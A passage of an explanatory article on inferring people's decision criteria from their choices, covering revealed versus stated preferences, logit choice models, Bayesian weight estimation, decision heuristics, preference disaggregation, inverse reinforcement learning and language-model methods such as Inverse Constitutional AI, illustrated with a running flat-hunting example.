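# Inferring a Person's Decision Criteria from Their Choices, and Why Stated and Revealed Preferences Diverge

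## Criteria, choices, and two kinds of evidence about what a person wants

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they say and what they choose. One form of it is inferring decision criteria, the considerations that count for or against an option when a particular person makes a particular kind of decision, such as renting a flat or appointing a colleague. In the late 1930s, economists studying consumers built a formal theory of inferring preferences from choices. Psychologists, market researchers and computer scientists have since worked on versions of the problem. Language models have recently become one of the tools because they can put a possible criterion into words and write new examples to test it on.

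Explicit lists of criteria make decisions more consistent, both within one person and across a group, and let outsiders inspect the reasoning, according to *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* (Castañeda, Mindel and colleagues, 2025). But the first list people write tends to be "only dubiously connected" to what they care about. A university department that plans to hire will often settle its criteria in an abstract discussion, such as by asking what it wants to be known for in five years. When committee members then read the applications, they notice a gap between the criteria they agreed on and what excites them about individual candidates. Part of that gap arises during the reading, because judging concrete examples can change a person's criteria, an effect known as criteria drift. The paper takes these claims from earlier research. Its own pilot, in which 11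 people used a tool called InDecision to think through an upcoming decision in their lives, did not measure how far people's listed criteria diverge from their choices.

### The flat example and the basic terms

Suppose a woman is looking for a flat. She rates each flat from 0 to 1 on three things, with higher always better.

| | Short commute | Daylight | Low rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
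| Flat Q | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

She says that commute matters most to her. Then she picks Q.

Each flat is an option, one concrete thing a person can choose. An attribute is a property on which options differ, such as rent or commuting time. A criterion is an attribute or principle that counts for or against an option in a person's decision. Most attributes of a flat, such as the colour of its front door, are not criteria for anyone. Some criteria are principles with no natural scale, such as never renting from a relative. A weight is a number that represents how much a criterion counts relative to the others.

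Her remark about commuting is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want or would choose. A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from the choices they make. Neither kind can be observed directly. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* distinguishes the two by whether they refer to immediate, actual choices, which only revealed preferences do. By that definition, "I would take P" is a stated preference, even though it is about a choice. Clicking on one of two flats described on a screen, with no lease at stake, falls somewhere between the two.

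The usual way to connect weights to choices is a weighted sum. If c, d and r are her weights on commute, daylight and rent, flat P scores 0.9c + 0.2d + 0.5r and flat Q scores 0.3c + 0.8d + 0.5r. The rent terms cancel, so P leads Q by 0.6(c − d). P therefore scores higher whenever commute weighs more than daylight, so Q cannot win if commute has the largest weight. At least one of four things must be wrong: her statement, her ratings, the weighted sum, or the assumption that a single pick shows which flat she ranks higher. The ratings also came from her, so even the inference from her choice depends partly on what she said.

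The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes partial preferences, which rank options on one aspect only, from total preferences, which rank them all things considered. Adding up weighted scores to get from partial to total preferences requires strong assumptions of independence. For example, the value the flat-hunter places on an extra hour of daylight must not depend on the length of her commute. That assumption could easily fail, since a person who leaves before dawn and returns after dark has little use for a bright kitchen. Some participants in the InDecision pilots also found importance ratings alone confining, and gravitated towards displays that could show dependencies and conditional preferences.

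Combining the rankings without the numbers causes a different problem. Suppose three flats rank X, Y, Z by commute, Y, Z, X by daylight, and Z, X, Y by rent. If one flat beats another by ranking higher on two of the three criteria, then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, so she has no best flat. The problem isn't limited to majority rule. The Encyclopedia cites a 1986 proof by Steedman and Krause that no rule for combining such rankings meets four plausible-looking conditions and always produces a complete order without cycles. Weights avoid the cycle but require assuming more about the person.

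### Samuelson's revealed preference

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of starting from choices in his 1938 article *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. Economists had long explained purchases by utility, which they first understood as a quantity of satisfaction. Nobody could measure it, and over the decades theorists gave up one assumption about it after another, including that it came in measurable amounts. By the 1930s they relied on indifference curves, which connect combinations of goods that a consumer likes equally well.

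Samuelson thought this retreat had stopped too early. If introspection could not show economists how utility behaves, many people would deny that it could show them the shape of an indifference curve either. An economist might instead believe in a shape because it yields plausible patterns of demand, but that argument is circular, because the shape is supposed to explain those patterns. Samuelson therefore started from observable purchases. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes this as reversing the order of the classical model, in which a person has preferences and their choices follow from them. In revealed preference theory, the choices come first and the preference ordering is a formal way of representing them.

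Purchases tell an economist nothing about preference unless they hang together in some way, and Samuelson needed a condition that he could state in prices and quantities alone. Economists now call it the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a consumer buys one basket when a different one was affordable, then they never buy the second basket when the first is affordable. A consumer violates it like this:

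- Week 1: tea costs £2 and coffee £1. She buys 3 teas and 1 coffee for £7, though 1 tea and 3 coffees would have cost £5.
- Week 2: tea costs £1 and coffee £2. She buys 1 tea and 3 coffees for £7, though 3 teas and 1 coffee would have cost £5.

Each week she passes over the cheaper basket, which is the one she buys in the other week. No fixed ranking of the two baskets fits both purchases, unless she likes them equally well and does not mind spending more than she has to. *Testing consumer theory* gives the general rule for consistent choices, following the economist Hal Varian. Suppose a consumer buys basket x₁ at prices p₁ and a different basket x₂ at prices p₂. If they could have afforded x₂ in the first period (p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·x₂), then they must not have been able to afford x₁ in the second (p₂·x₂ < p₂·x₁). An observer can check this from till receipts without asking the shopper anything.

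Samuelson soon took a milder line, and from around mid-1938 he argued for a theory that kept utility only as a ranking. Economists' distrust of what people say lasted longer. One everyday reason for it is that a purchase costs money and a statement doesn't. Another seemed to come from stated preference surveys, which economists use to value things that have no market price, such as a cleaner environment or a lower risk of accidents. The answers contradicted one another. For instance, what people would pay for a thing did not match what they would accept to go without it. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation*, recounts that many economists at first blamed the questionnaires or the hypothetical questions. Experimenters then offered people real choices over familiar consumer goods and found the same kinds of inconsistency. Lying and carelessness may still be worse in surveys than in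 shops, but inconsistency is a poor reason to trust choices over statements, because it appears in both.

### Sen's objection

A deeper objection comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but would have taken an apple if there had been two.

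Taken alone, these choices look inconsistent. The guest takes nothing when there is only one apple, but takes that same apple when a second is also available. The choices are consistent once we know that the guest wants an apple but also wants to avoid taking the last one.

Defenders of consistency conditions reply that the options should be described more fully. "The last apple" and "an apple with another left behind" are different options, and the contradiction disappears once the analyst lists them separately. But someone has to decide that being the last apple belongs in the description and that the colour of the bowl does not. Observing more dinners might help settle that, but an analyst who can redescribe the options after every surprise can make any pattern of behaviour consistent, and the condition then rules nothing out. Sen's point was that keeping the condition useful requires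 some view about what could matter to the guest.

Beliefs create the same problem as manners. A tenant who would rather take a certain flat than stay put may decide to stay after the agent mentions a second flat in the same building at a third of the rent. Her tastes have not changed, but the low rent suggests that something is wrong with the building. People may also conceal their preferences. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* reports Sen's argument that the word "revealed" presupposes an inner state for behaviour to reveal, and that whether an action expresses that state or serves some covert, strategic end is an open empirical question. A buyer who walks away from a flat in the hope of a lower price has not shown that she dislikes it.

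Choices are still evidence of what a person wants, but an observer who infers a preference from a choice always assumes something about what the person believed and was trying to do. These assumptions are usually safe for a shopper buying coffee. For the flat-hunter, they include at least that she knew how long each commute was and that she was choosing for herself.

### Three things an observer might want to know

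Sen had complained earlier, in *Rational Fools* (1977), that economists give a person one preference ordering and use it to represent the person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked. People who build systems for inferring criteria face a similar question, because they might want to predict the next choice, describe how the person decided, or identify the criteria the person would endorse on reflection, and a system that does one of these well may not do the others well.

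For prediction, it hardly matters whether the criteria in the model are real. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson compared economic models of maximisation to a physicist's account of Galileo's ball, which rolls down a slope as if to minimise a certain mathematical quantity. The account is useful to the physicist even though the ball has no such aim. *Preferences as fairness judgments* similarly compares a value function fitted to choice data, on a strictly behaviourist reading, to a formula for the path of a falling leaf, which describes a regularity with no moral weight. A company deciding which features to put in a fitness app may need only a model that describes such regularities. The natural test of the model is held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions among choices not used to fit it.

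A description of how someone decided has to meet a harder standard. The flat-hunter might add up weighted scores, with daylight weighted most heavily, or she might reject any flat with daylight below 0.3 and then take the shortest commute among the rest. Both rules lead to Q, but her remark about commuting is false under the first and arguably true under the second. A further choice between Q and a flat with a commute score of 0.9 and daylight of 0.4 might show which rule she uses. She would take the new flat under the second rule, but would stay with Q under the first if daylight's weight were large enough. The rules would agree on many other pairs, so a model could predict her choices very well while misdescribing how she makes them.

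There is disagreement about whether preferences exist apart from behaviour. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs are only constructs for redescribing behaviour, and mentalism as the view that they are real phenomena, on a par with electrons. They defend mentalism as the better fit with scientific practice, though behaviourism remains influential in economics. For a strict behaviourist, the two accounts of the flat-hunter differ only in the choices they predict. Ordinary usage favours mentalism, since we speak of people having preferences about cases they will never face. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, also distinguish mental preferences, which may concern hypothetical cases, from choices.

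Most people would want an adviser to act on the criteria they would endorse on reflection, but these are the hardest to identify. Many behavioural economists assume that people have complete and consistent "true" preferences, and that errors and biases distort their choices. On this view, the analyst's job is to remove the distortions. Sugden doubts that such preferences always exist. He imagines a person who unexpectedly wins a competition and may take either €100 for certain or an even chance of €250 or nothing. The gamble looks fairly attractive if the winner sees both options as possible gains, but worse if they already think of the €100 as theirs and see the gamble as a risk of losing it. Sugden holds that if the winner would choose differently under the two descriptions, it is a mistake to ask which choice is the true one. The theory of rational choice requires a consistent ordering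 of preferences, but it provides no way to identify which consistent ordering is the person's own.

One practical response is to ask the person again. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, whose 2001 method for correcting survey answers is Sugden's main subject, thought the best procedure, cost aside, would be for an interviewer to ask people to reconsider their inconsistent choices in an interactive session. They offered their statistical correction as a "quick and dirty" substitute. Such a session produces evidence about what someone endorses, but it may also create the preference it records. The person may also give the valid answer that they have no firm preference.

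The flat-hunter has not had such a session. A model that gives daylight more weight than commute fits her one choice, but it may or may not describe how she reasoned at the viewing. We also can't tell from the model what she would do if someone asked her to compare her remark about commuting with her choice of Q. She might take back the remark or give up the flat.

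## Estimating how much each criterion counts from a set of choices

The flat-hunter's choice of Q conflicts with her remark about commuting only if a single choice shows which flat she ranks higher. People misread listings, choose in a hurry and waver over close calls, so an observer needs a way to treat a choice as evidence that might mislead. One way is to use a choice model, an assumed rule that links a person's preferences to the probability of each choice, including mistaken ones. The observer can then estimate the weight of each criterion from the person's choices. The standard methods require a list of attributes and each option's score on them in advance.

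### From scores to probabilities

The usual choice model begins with the weighted sum. If V(P) and V(Q) are the two flats' scores, then

probability of choosing Q over P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(V(Q) − V(P))))

where s is a positive number called the scale factor. The function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Two flats with equal scores each have a probability of 0.5, and the further one flat pulls ahead, the more likely she is to choose it.

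The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this rule in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, giving each option a single strength. Economists call it the logit rule and, following McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), calculate each option's strength from its attributes. With three or more options, the probability of choosing one is its e^(sV) divided by the sum of e^(sV) over all the options.

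One justification for the rule assumes that a person always picks the option with the highest total of score and random error. The error includes slips of attention and anything the observer left off the list, such as the smell of the stairwell. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly logistic. Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, credit McFadden with the proof. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, remarked that people could use or misuse this formula, the logit model, without any theory of choice behind it.

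The scale factor sets how reliably the higher-scoring option is chosen. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides, *Multinomial logit*, show that at a scale of zero every option is equally likely whatever its score, and that as the scale grows without limit the person always chooses the highest-scoring one. If one of two flats scores 0.24 higher than the other, the probability of choosing it is 0.56 at scale 1, 0.77 at scale 5 and 0.99 at scale 20. A low scale may only reflect attributes missing from the observer's list, rather than careless choices.

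Researchers who train language models on people's comparisons of answers use the same formula and call the scale the rationality parameter. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that they normally keep it fixed for all the feedback they collect, and proposes varying it with the expected reliability of each answer. An observer of the flat-hunter might likewise use a higher scale for choices she made after visiting both flats than for those she made while scrolling on a bus.

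Choices do not determine the scale and the size of the weights separately. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the rule with a temperature, equal to one divided by the scale. They show that multiplying the weights and the temperature by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. A large fitted coefficient on daylight could therefore mean that daylight matters a lot or that the person chooses very consistently. The usual remedy is a convention, such as setting the scale to 1 or, as Shen and colleagues do, requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1.

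The convention alone is not enough if the options are too alike. Weights of 0.2 on commute, 0.6 on daylight and 0.2 on rent, at scale 5, give Q a probability of 0.77 against P. Weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 at scale 10 give exactly the same probability. However many choices between P and Q an observer sees, they cannot tell a moderately consistent person who cares a lot about daylight from a very consistent one who cares somewhat less. The observer also needs to see choices between flats that differ in other ways.

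### Updating on the flat-hunter's choices

Suppose the observer fixes the scale at 5 and considers only two hypotheses about the flat-hunter. The first is that commute matters most to her, as she said, and the second is that daylight does.

| Hypothesis | Weights (commute, daylight, rent) | Score of P | Score of Q | Probability of choosing Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute matters most | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
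| Daylight matters most | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Before seeing any choice, the observer thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely. She then picks Q. Using Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to her picking Q, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The probability of the daylight hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.77. Her choice was about 3.3 times as likely under the daylight hypothesis as under the other, so the odds in favor of the daylight hypothesis move from 1:1 to about 3.3:1.

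If she then chooses the brighter flat from another pair with the same gap in scores, the odds multiply by 3.3 again, to about 11 to 1, and the probability of the daylight hypothesis rises to 0.92. If she instead chooses the flat with the shorter commute, the two choices cancel out and the odds return to even.

The 0.92 depends on the assumed scale. At scale 20, her first choice alone would have raised the probability of the daylight hypothesis to 0.99. The calculation also assumes that her second choice adds new evidence. If the agent shows her P and Q again the next morning and she repeats her answer from memory, the same evidence is counted twice. The 0.92 also assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true, but her actual weights may match neither.

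Real applications consider all possible weights at once. A common method, maximum likelihood, selects the weights that make the observed choices most probable. This can go badly wrong with little data. If some set of weights ranks the chosen option higher in every pair, multiplying those weights by ten fits the choices even better, and multiplying them by a hundred fits better still, so the fitted model approaches complete certainty about every choice.

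Cao and colleagues used survey data from 822 people, each of whom chose 16 times between two energy policies. The policies differed in their sources of electricity, monthly bill, climate emissions and health-related pollution. The researchers fitted a separate logit model to ten of each person's choices and tested it on the other six. The models most often predicted five or six of those six correctly. But 642 of the models gave at least one choice a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and ten choices are too few to justify that certainty.

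A Bayesian method starts from a prior distribution over the weights and estimates how much uncertainty is left after the choices. Shen and colleagues used one to personalise language models. They had a library of models, each trained to do well on one measure of quality, and blended them in proportion to the weights they inferred from pairwise choices. They used 29 measures for summaries of radiology reports, 21 for image captions and 16 for short stories. Most of the users were language models playing a described persona.

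In a separate simulation, with choices generated by the assumed model itself, 90% intervals for the weights divided by the temperature contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 choices and 89.2% after 25. Intervals drawn from the prior alone had similar coverage and width, so the choices had hardly narrowed the estimates. Even so, the simulated personas preferred blends based on as few as 10 comparisons to an equal blend in all three tasks. Maximum likelihood gave weights that varied more from one small sample of choices to the next, but the personas still often preferred its blends.

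So an inferred set of weights can be useful well before anyone could responsibly tell the person how much they care about each criterion. Telling them requires tighter estimates and some check against the person's own account. Researchers have done this check by comparing fitted weights with self-reported ones.

### Attributes that vary together

Observing more choices does not always help. Suppose every bright flat in a city is also quiet, because the bright ones are on high floors, and each flat gets the same score for quiet as for daylight. A flat that scores 0.8 on both gains 0.8 times the sum of the daylight and quiet weights, so a person's choices can reveal that sum but not how it is split between the two criteria. A woman who puts 0.6 on daylight and nothing on quiet will make every choice with the same probability as a woman who does the reverse, and even a thousand choices will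 not let an observer tell them apart.

Shen and colleagues prove that, in general, choices carry no direct information about any change in the weights that doesn't alter the score differences between the compared options. A Bayesian program will still give separate weights for daylight and quiet, but the split between them comes from the prior. The proof also limits what a short session can reveal, because normalised weights on 29 criteria can vary in 28 independent directions, and ten comparisons can give direct information about at most ten of them.

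Held-out accuracy will not reveal the problem, because the held-out choices come from the same city. The two women's choices look identical until one option is a bright flat beside a railway line, and that one choice distinguishes them better than the previous thousand. For example, two flats might have the same rent and commute, but one scores 0.8 on daylight and 0.2 on quiet and the other the reverse. At scale 5, the woman who cares about light takes the bright flat with probability 0.86, and the woman who cares about quiet takes it with probability 0.14.

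In real markets, product attributes often vary together. If all the fast cars at a dealership are also German and expensive, researchers can't tell from its sales records which of these features people are paying for. They therefore often describe invented products whose attributes vary independently, and ask people to choose between them. This makes it easier to separate the criteria, but the choices are less realistic because participants don't have to live with what they choose.

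### Shortcuts that a weighted sum misdescribes

A weighted sum lets strength on one attribute make up for weakness on another, and psychologists call such rules compensatory. People also use rules that don't allow this, and *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection* describes several. Under a lexicographic rule, a person picks the option that is best on the most important attribute and looks at the next attribute only to break a tie. Under elimination by aspects, a person discards every option that falls short on one attribute, then repeats this with another attribute until one option remains. An equal-weight rule is still a sum, but it ignores differences in importance.

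Moral choices may involve vetoes. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes theories in which people treat some considerations as prohibitions that no amount of benefit can outweigh. The flat-hunter would have a veto if she refused to rent from a relative however low the rent. A weighted sum with a very large negative weight could fit her refusals, but it would imply that some discount would change her mind.

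The daylight weights and a rule of going by daylight alone both favour Q over P, but they disagree about these two flats:

| | Short commute | Daylight | Low rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat M | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Flat N | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, M scores 0.40 and N scores 0.66, so at scale 5 she would choose M with probability 0.21. If she decides on daylight alone, she chooses M, though it is barely brighter than N and far worse on every other criterion.

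An observer can treat the shortcut as one more hypothesis. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) sets out a lexicographic rule called take-the-best, an unweighted vote and the weighted sum as rivals, all with the same logistic noise plus a small chance that the person guesses. For simplicity, suppose the daylight-only chooser makes no errors apart from guessing one time in ten. She then takes M with probability 0.95. If the shortcut and the weighted sum start out equally likely, seeing the flat-hunter take M raises the shortcut's probability to 0.82. But a weighted sum with 0.96 on daylight and 0.02 on each of the other criteria would also favour M, with probability 0.58, so a few choices may not distinguish a shortcut from a very lopsided set of weights.

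*Neural Signatures of Rational and Heuristic Choice Strategies* reports an experiment in which the weighted sum predicted 80% of choices and take-the-best predicted 71.4%. Both figures are high partly because the two rules made the same prediction on 61% of trials. On the other 39%, the weighted sum was right 60% of the time and take-the-best 40%, so neither described everyone's choices well.

Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026), in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, looked at the same question person by person. They gave 54 people 450 quick choices between pairs of job candidates rated from 1 to 9 on three, four or five attributes. When the weighted average and take-the-best favored different candidates, 69% of participants mostly chose the one with the higher weighted average if there were three or four attributes, and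 63% did if there were five. The rest mostly chose the candidate favored by take-the-best. People tended to stay in the same group as the number of attributes changed.

Their simulations raise a harder problem, which is that different ways of deciding can produce the same fitted weights. They programmed an artificial chooser to look at only one of three attributes each time, picked at random, with the most important coming up half the time, the next a third of the time and the last a sixth. When the researchers fitted weights to its choices, they got the same 3 to 2 to 1 pattern as they got from an artificial chooser that averaged all three attributes with some noise. For the one-attribute chooser, a weight is the share of choices in which it looks at an attribute. The weights can't show how much extra rent it would accept for a given amount of light, because it never trades one attribute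 off against another.

Response times offered a way to tell the two strategies apart. Suppose two candidates differ by 6, −6 and −4 points on the three attributes, and another two differ by 2, −2 and 0, with weighted averages equally close in both pairs. A person who looks at a single attribute should decide faster on the first pair, because every attribute differs more there, while a person who averages should take about as long on both. Atun and colleagues found almost no relation between the spread of the differences and speed, even among participants whose accuracy was consistent with the random one-attribute strategy.

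That is evidence that these participants were averaging. But the experimenters gave them the weights and told them after each choice whether it was correct according to the weighted average, which is close to training them to use the rule. Someone looking for a flat gets neither the weights nor the feedback, and may have to work out her weights as she goes.

A mismatched choice model can even reverse a preference that is plain in the data. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a person who mildly prefers A to both B and C, but strongly prefers B to C. This might happen if the difference between B and C is obvious while A's advantages are subtle. Suppose the person picks A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% and B over C 73%, with equally many comparisons of each pair. A Bradley-Terry model gives each option a single strength, and B's frequent wins over C raise its best-fitting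 strength above A's. The model then predicts that the person will choose B over A slightly more often than not, although they chose A in 55% of those comparisons.

A more flexible model may fit a person's choices better, but it needs more data, and people will make only so many choices before they lose patience. Cao and colleagues simulated choosers who followed five different rules and fitted four kinds of model to their choices, from the logit to a neural network. No model was best for every rule. For a chooser who decided by the most important attribute on which the options differed noticeably, the neural network did best when it had 300 choices to learn from. With 100 or fewer, the best was a generalised additive model, which replaces each attribute's fixed weight with a curve. On the real energy survey, however, with ten choices per person, the additive model did worst of the four and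 typically got only three or four of the six test choices right.

### Keeping every value function that fits

Operations researchers worked on this problem for managers who had to choose between suppliers or sites and could rank some of them, but could not give the numbers behind the ranking. They use the term preference disaggregation for working back from overall judgements to criteria. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* that the method is appealing because comparing whole options takes less effort than giving weights directly, which requires people to understand both the model's parameters and their own preferences.

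The best-known method is UTA, which Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos introduced in 1982. It gives each criterion a value curve made of straight segments. For daylight, moving from 0 to 0.5 might add 0.5 to a flat's value, and moving from 0.5 to 1 only another 0.1, since a room that is already bright gains little from more sun. Q, at 0.8, gets 0.56 for daylight, and P, at 0.2, gets 0.20. The criterion's weight is the total rise of its curve, here 0.6.

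The person ranks a few familiar options, and the analyst turns the ranking into inequalities, such as "the value of Q must exceed the value of P". A linear programme, a standard way of optimising a quantity under constraints, then finds the curves that break these inequalities by as little as possible. The curves may never slope downwards, and their total rises must sum to 1. According to *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024), the curves reproduce the person's judgements if the remaining error is zero and only approximate them if it is above zero.

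Even when the error is zero, more than one answer usually fits the choices. With straight-line values, her choice of Q over P requires only that daylight weigh more than commute, and infinitely many sets of weights meet that condition. UTA reports one of these sets, while robust ordinal regression keeps them all. *Improving preference disaggregation in multicriteria decision making* (2023) describes UTA-GMS, a generalisation of UTA that returns the set of value functions compatible with the person's judgements.

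The analyst can then check which conclusions hold across the whole set of compatible functions. Suppose a third flat scores 0.5 on commute, 0.9 on daylight and 0.5 on rent. It beats a flat with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 whenever daylight has more weight than commute, so her one choice settles that comparison. It beats a flat with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 only if daylight has more weight than rent, and her choice of Q gives no information about rent. A system that keeps the whole set can make a recommendation in the first case and ask another question in the second. If the person needs a single answer without further questions, some versions put a probability distribution over the compatible functions or use a scoring procedure to pick a recommendation.

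Zhou and colleagues apply a similar idea to the list of criteria itself. Their method finds every set of criteria that reproduces the person's judgements and from which no criterion can be removed. Criteria that appear in all of these sets are core, and criteria that appear in none are redundant. In the city where bright flats are always quiet, either daylight or quiet alone would explain her choice of Q, so neither would be core. Reporting this ambiguity is more honest than giving a pair of precise-looking weights, and she could quickly resolve it by saying which criterion matters to her.

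If a person makes one mistaken choice, a method that keeps only the value functions satisfying every inequality rules out their true weights, whereas the logit rule only makes those weights less probable. UTA avoids ruling them out by letting some inequalities fail. Gajos and Weld (2005), in *Preference Elicitation for Interface Optimization*, took a similar approach with Arnauld, a program that learned which on-screen controls a person preferred, such as a slider or a drop-down list. It turned each choice into an inequality on the weights, then looked for weights that satisfied the inequalities by the widest possible margin. It could break some inequalities at a penalty, so it could still find weights when answers contradicted each other. Gajos and Weld report that it matched the results of a Bayesian method and ran much faster, but it did not produce the Bayesian method's probabilities.

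The operations researchers also treat contradictions differently. *Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation* (Dutta, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) quotes a statement of the field's assumption that preferences "do not pre-exist" in the decision-maker's mind. On that view, when two of the flat-hunter's judgements conflict, the analyst should show her the conflict and let her change one of them, whereas a logit model would average over both.

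### Inferring rewards from sequences of actions

When a person searches for a flat, what she does at each step depends on what she expects at the next. Inverse reinforcement learning extends the inference to such sequences. The observer describes the situation as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each new state. A reward function assigns a number to every action in every state. The observer looks for the reward function that best explains what the person did, assuming that she tends to act in ways that earn a high total reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of attributes, the unknowns are again the weights. The logit is again a common choice model, but an action's score is now its immediate reward plus the total reward the person can expect afterwards.

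This last addition matters a great deal. Suppose the flat-hunter has the daylight weights, which make P worth 0.40 to her and her present room worth 0.10. An agent offers her P today only. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that a flat like Q, worth 0.64, will come up tomorrow, and that otherwise she will stay in her room, waiting is worth about 0.51. At scale 5 she turns P down with probability 0.63. If her weights are the same but she puts the chance at 25%, waiting is worth about 0.24 and she turns P down with probability 0.30. An observer who ignores tomorrow may conclude from a refusal that she prefers her present room to P, and one who misjudges her expectations will get her weights wrong in a less obvious way. Formal results discussed later show that more data does not generally correct these errors.

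The observer can also ask people to compare whole sequences. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) adds up the reward over every step of a sequence and applies the Bradley-Terry rule to the totals. It tests this approach on three simulated robot tasks. Each task's predefined true reward function generated the preferences, so the researchers could check what the learner got wrong. The learner had 52,326 comparisons to learn from.

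| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success rate, robot trained on the learned reward | Success rate, robot trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the example sequences had the spoon in front of the person's face, where bringing it closer to the mouth and moving it towards the back of the head are the same motion. The learned reward gave higher scores to moving the spoon towards the back of the head, and it predicted the held-out comparisons almost perfectly. The robot trained on this reward tried to carry the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

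Light and quiet in the flat example are confounded in the same way, and Tien and colleagues' results show when confusing them causes problems. A model that gives weight to the wrong criterion can predict choices among ordinary flats for years. It becomes unreliable when someone uses it to search for the flat with the highest score, because the search will favour unusual flats that have one quality without the other, such as a silent basement with no windows.

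## Proposing candidate criteria in words

The methods described so far can weigh only the attributes that somebody has listed. Listing them is hard for flats and harder for text options. Two chatbot answers may differ in tone, length, accuracy, layout and many other ways, and nobody knows beforehand which of these matter to the person choosing. Researchers have recently begun to use language models to propose criteria in words, and then to test those criteria against people's choices.

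Most of this research uses choices between chatbot answers, which AI developers need in large numbers to train and rank their models. Three collections come up repeatedly. AlpacaEval has 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. Chatbot Arena records the choices of members of the public who typed their own questions. PRISM covers about 8,000 conversations with 1,396 people, many about contested topics such as abortion and religion.

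### Inverse Constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers during training. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this process backwards. They start with people's judgements and look for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce them. Formally, they want the list of at most n principles that maximises the share of comparisons on which a language model, following the list, picks the same option as the person did. Nobody can search every possible sentence, so they use a five-step procedure:

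1. A language model sees one comparison and which option won, and proposes principles that would explain the result, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every comparison, with two differently worded prompts that each ask for several principles.
2. An embedding model turns each principle into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups the near-duplicates.
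3. The program keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. The language model goes back through the comparisons and records whether each principle favours the first option, favours the second or does not apply.
5. The program drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons or that do not help to reproduce the choices. It ranks the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top n.

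Suppose the procedure runs on twenty of the flat-hunter's choices. Her choice of Q over P might yield "choose the flat with more daylight" or, since Q has the longer commute, "choose the flat further from work". That choice supports both criteria equally well. If she also chose several bright flats near work over dim ones further out, the fourth step will count those choices against the second criterion.

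Testing matters more than the other steps. When Findeis and colleagues removed the testing and filtering, performance fell on all four datasets, and it was no better than chance on the two where the choices ran against the language model's own tendencies. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any single choice, so the reason is weak evidence of the person's criteria until it has correctly predicted other choices.

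The researchers first tried the full procedure on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They made thirty pairs of texts that followed three arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The lists the procedure produced often closely matched these rules.

Real choices are harder to use as a test. Developers have usually trained language models on similar judgements, so the models can already predict many of these choices without a list of principles. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every choice in AlpacaEval, so that the answer most people disliked became the winner. They derived principles from 65 reversed comparisons and tested them on another 65. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices with the principles and 27% without them. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so their effect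 depends partly on which model uses them.

They also ran the procedure on two Chatbot Arena users with clearly different tastes, who had made 9 and 12 choices. Each user's list of three principles helped the model reproduce that user's choices but worked poorly for the other's. The researchers had too few choices to hold any back for testing, so the result shows that the lists fit the users' past choices but not how well they would predict new ones.

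### Coverage and accuracy

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, define two measures of a single principle:

coverage = comparisons to which the principle applies / all comparisons

accuracy = comparisons it gets right / comparisons to which it applies

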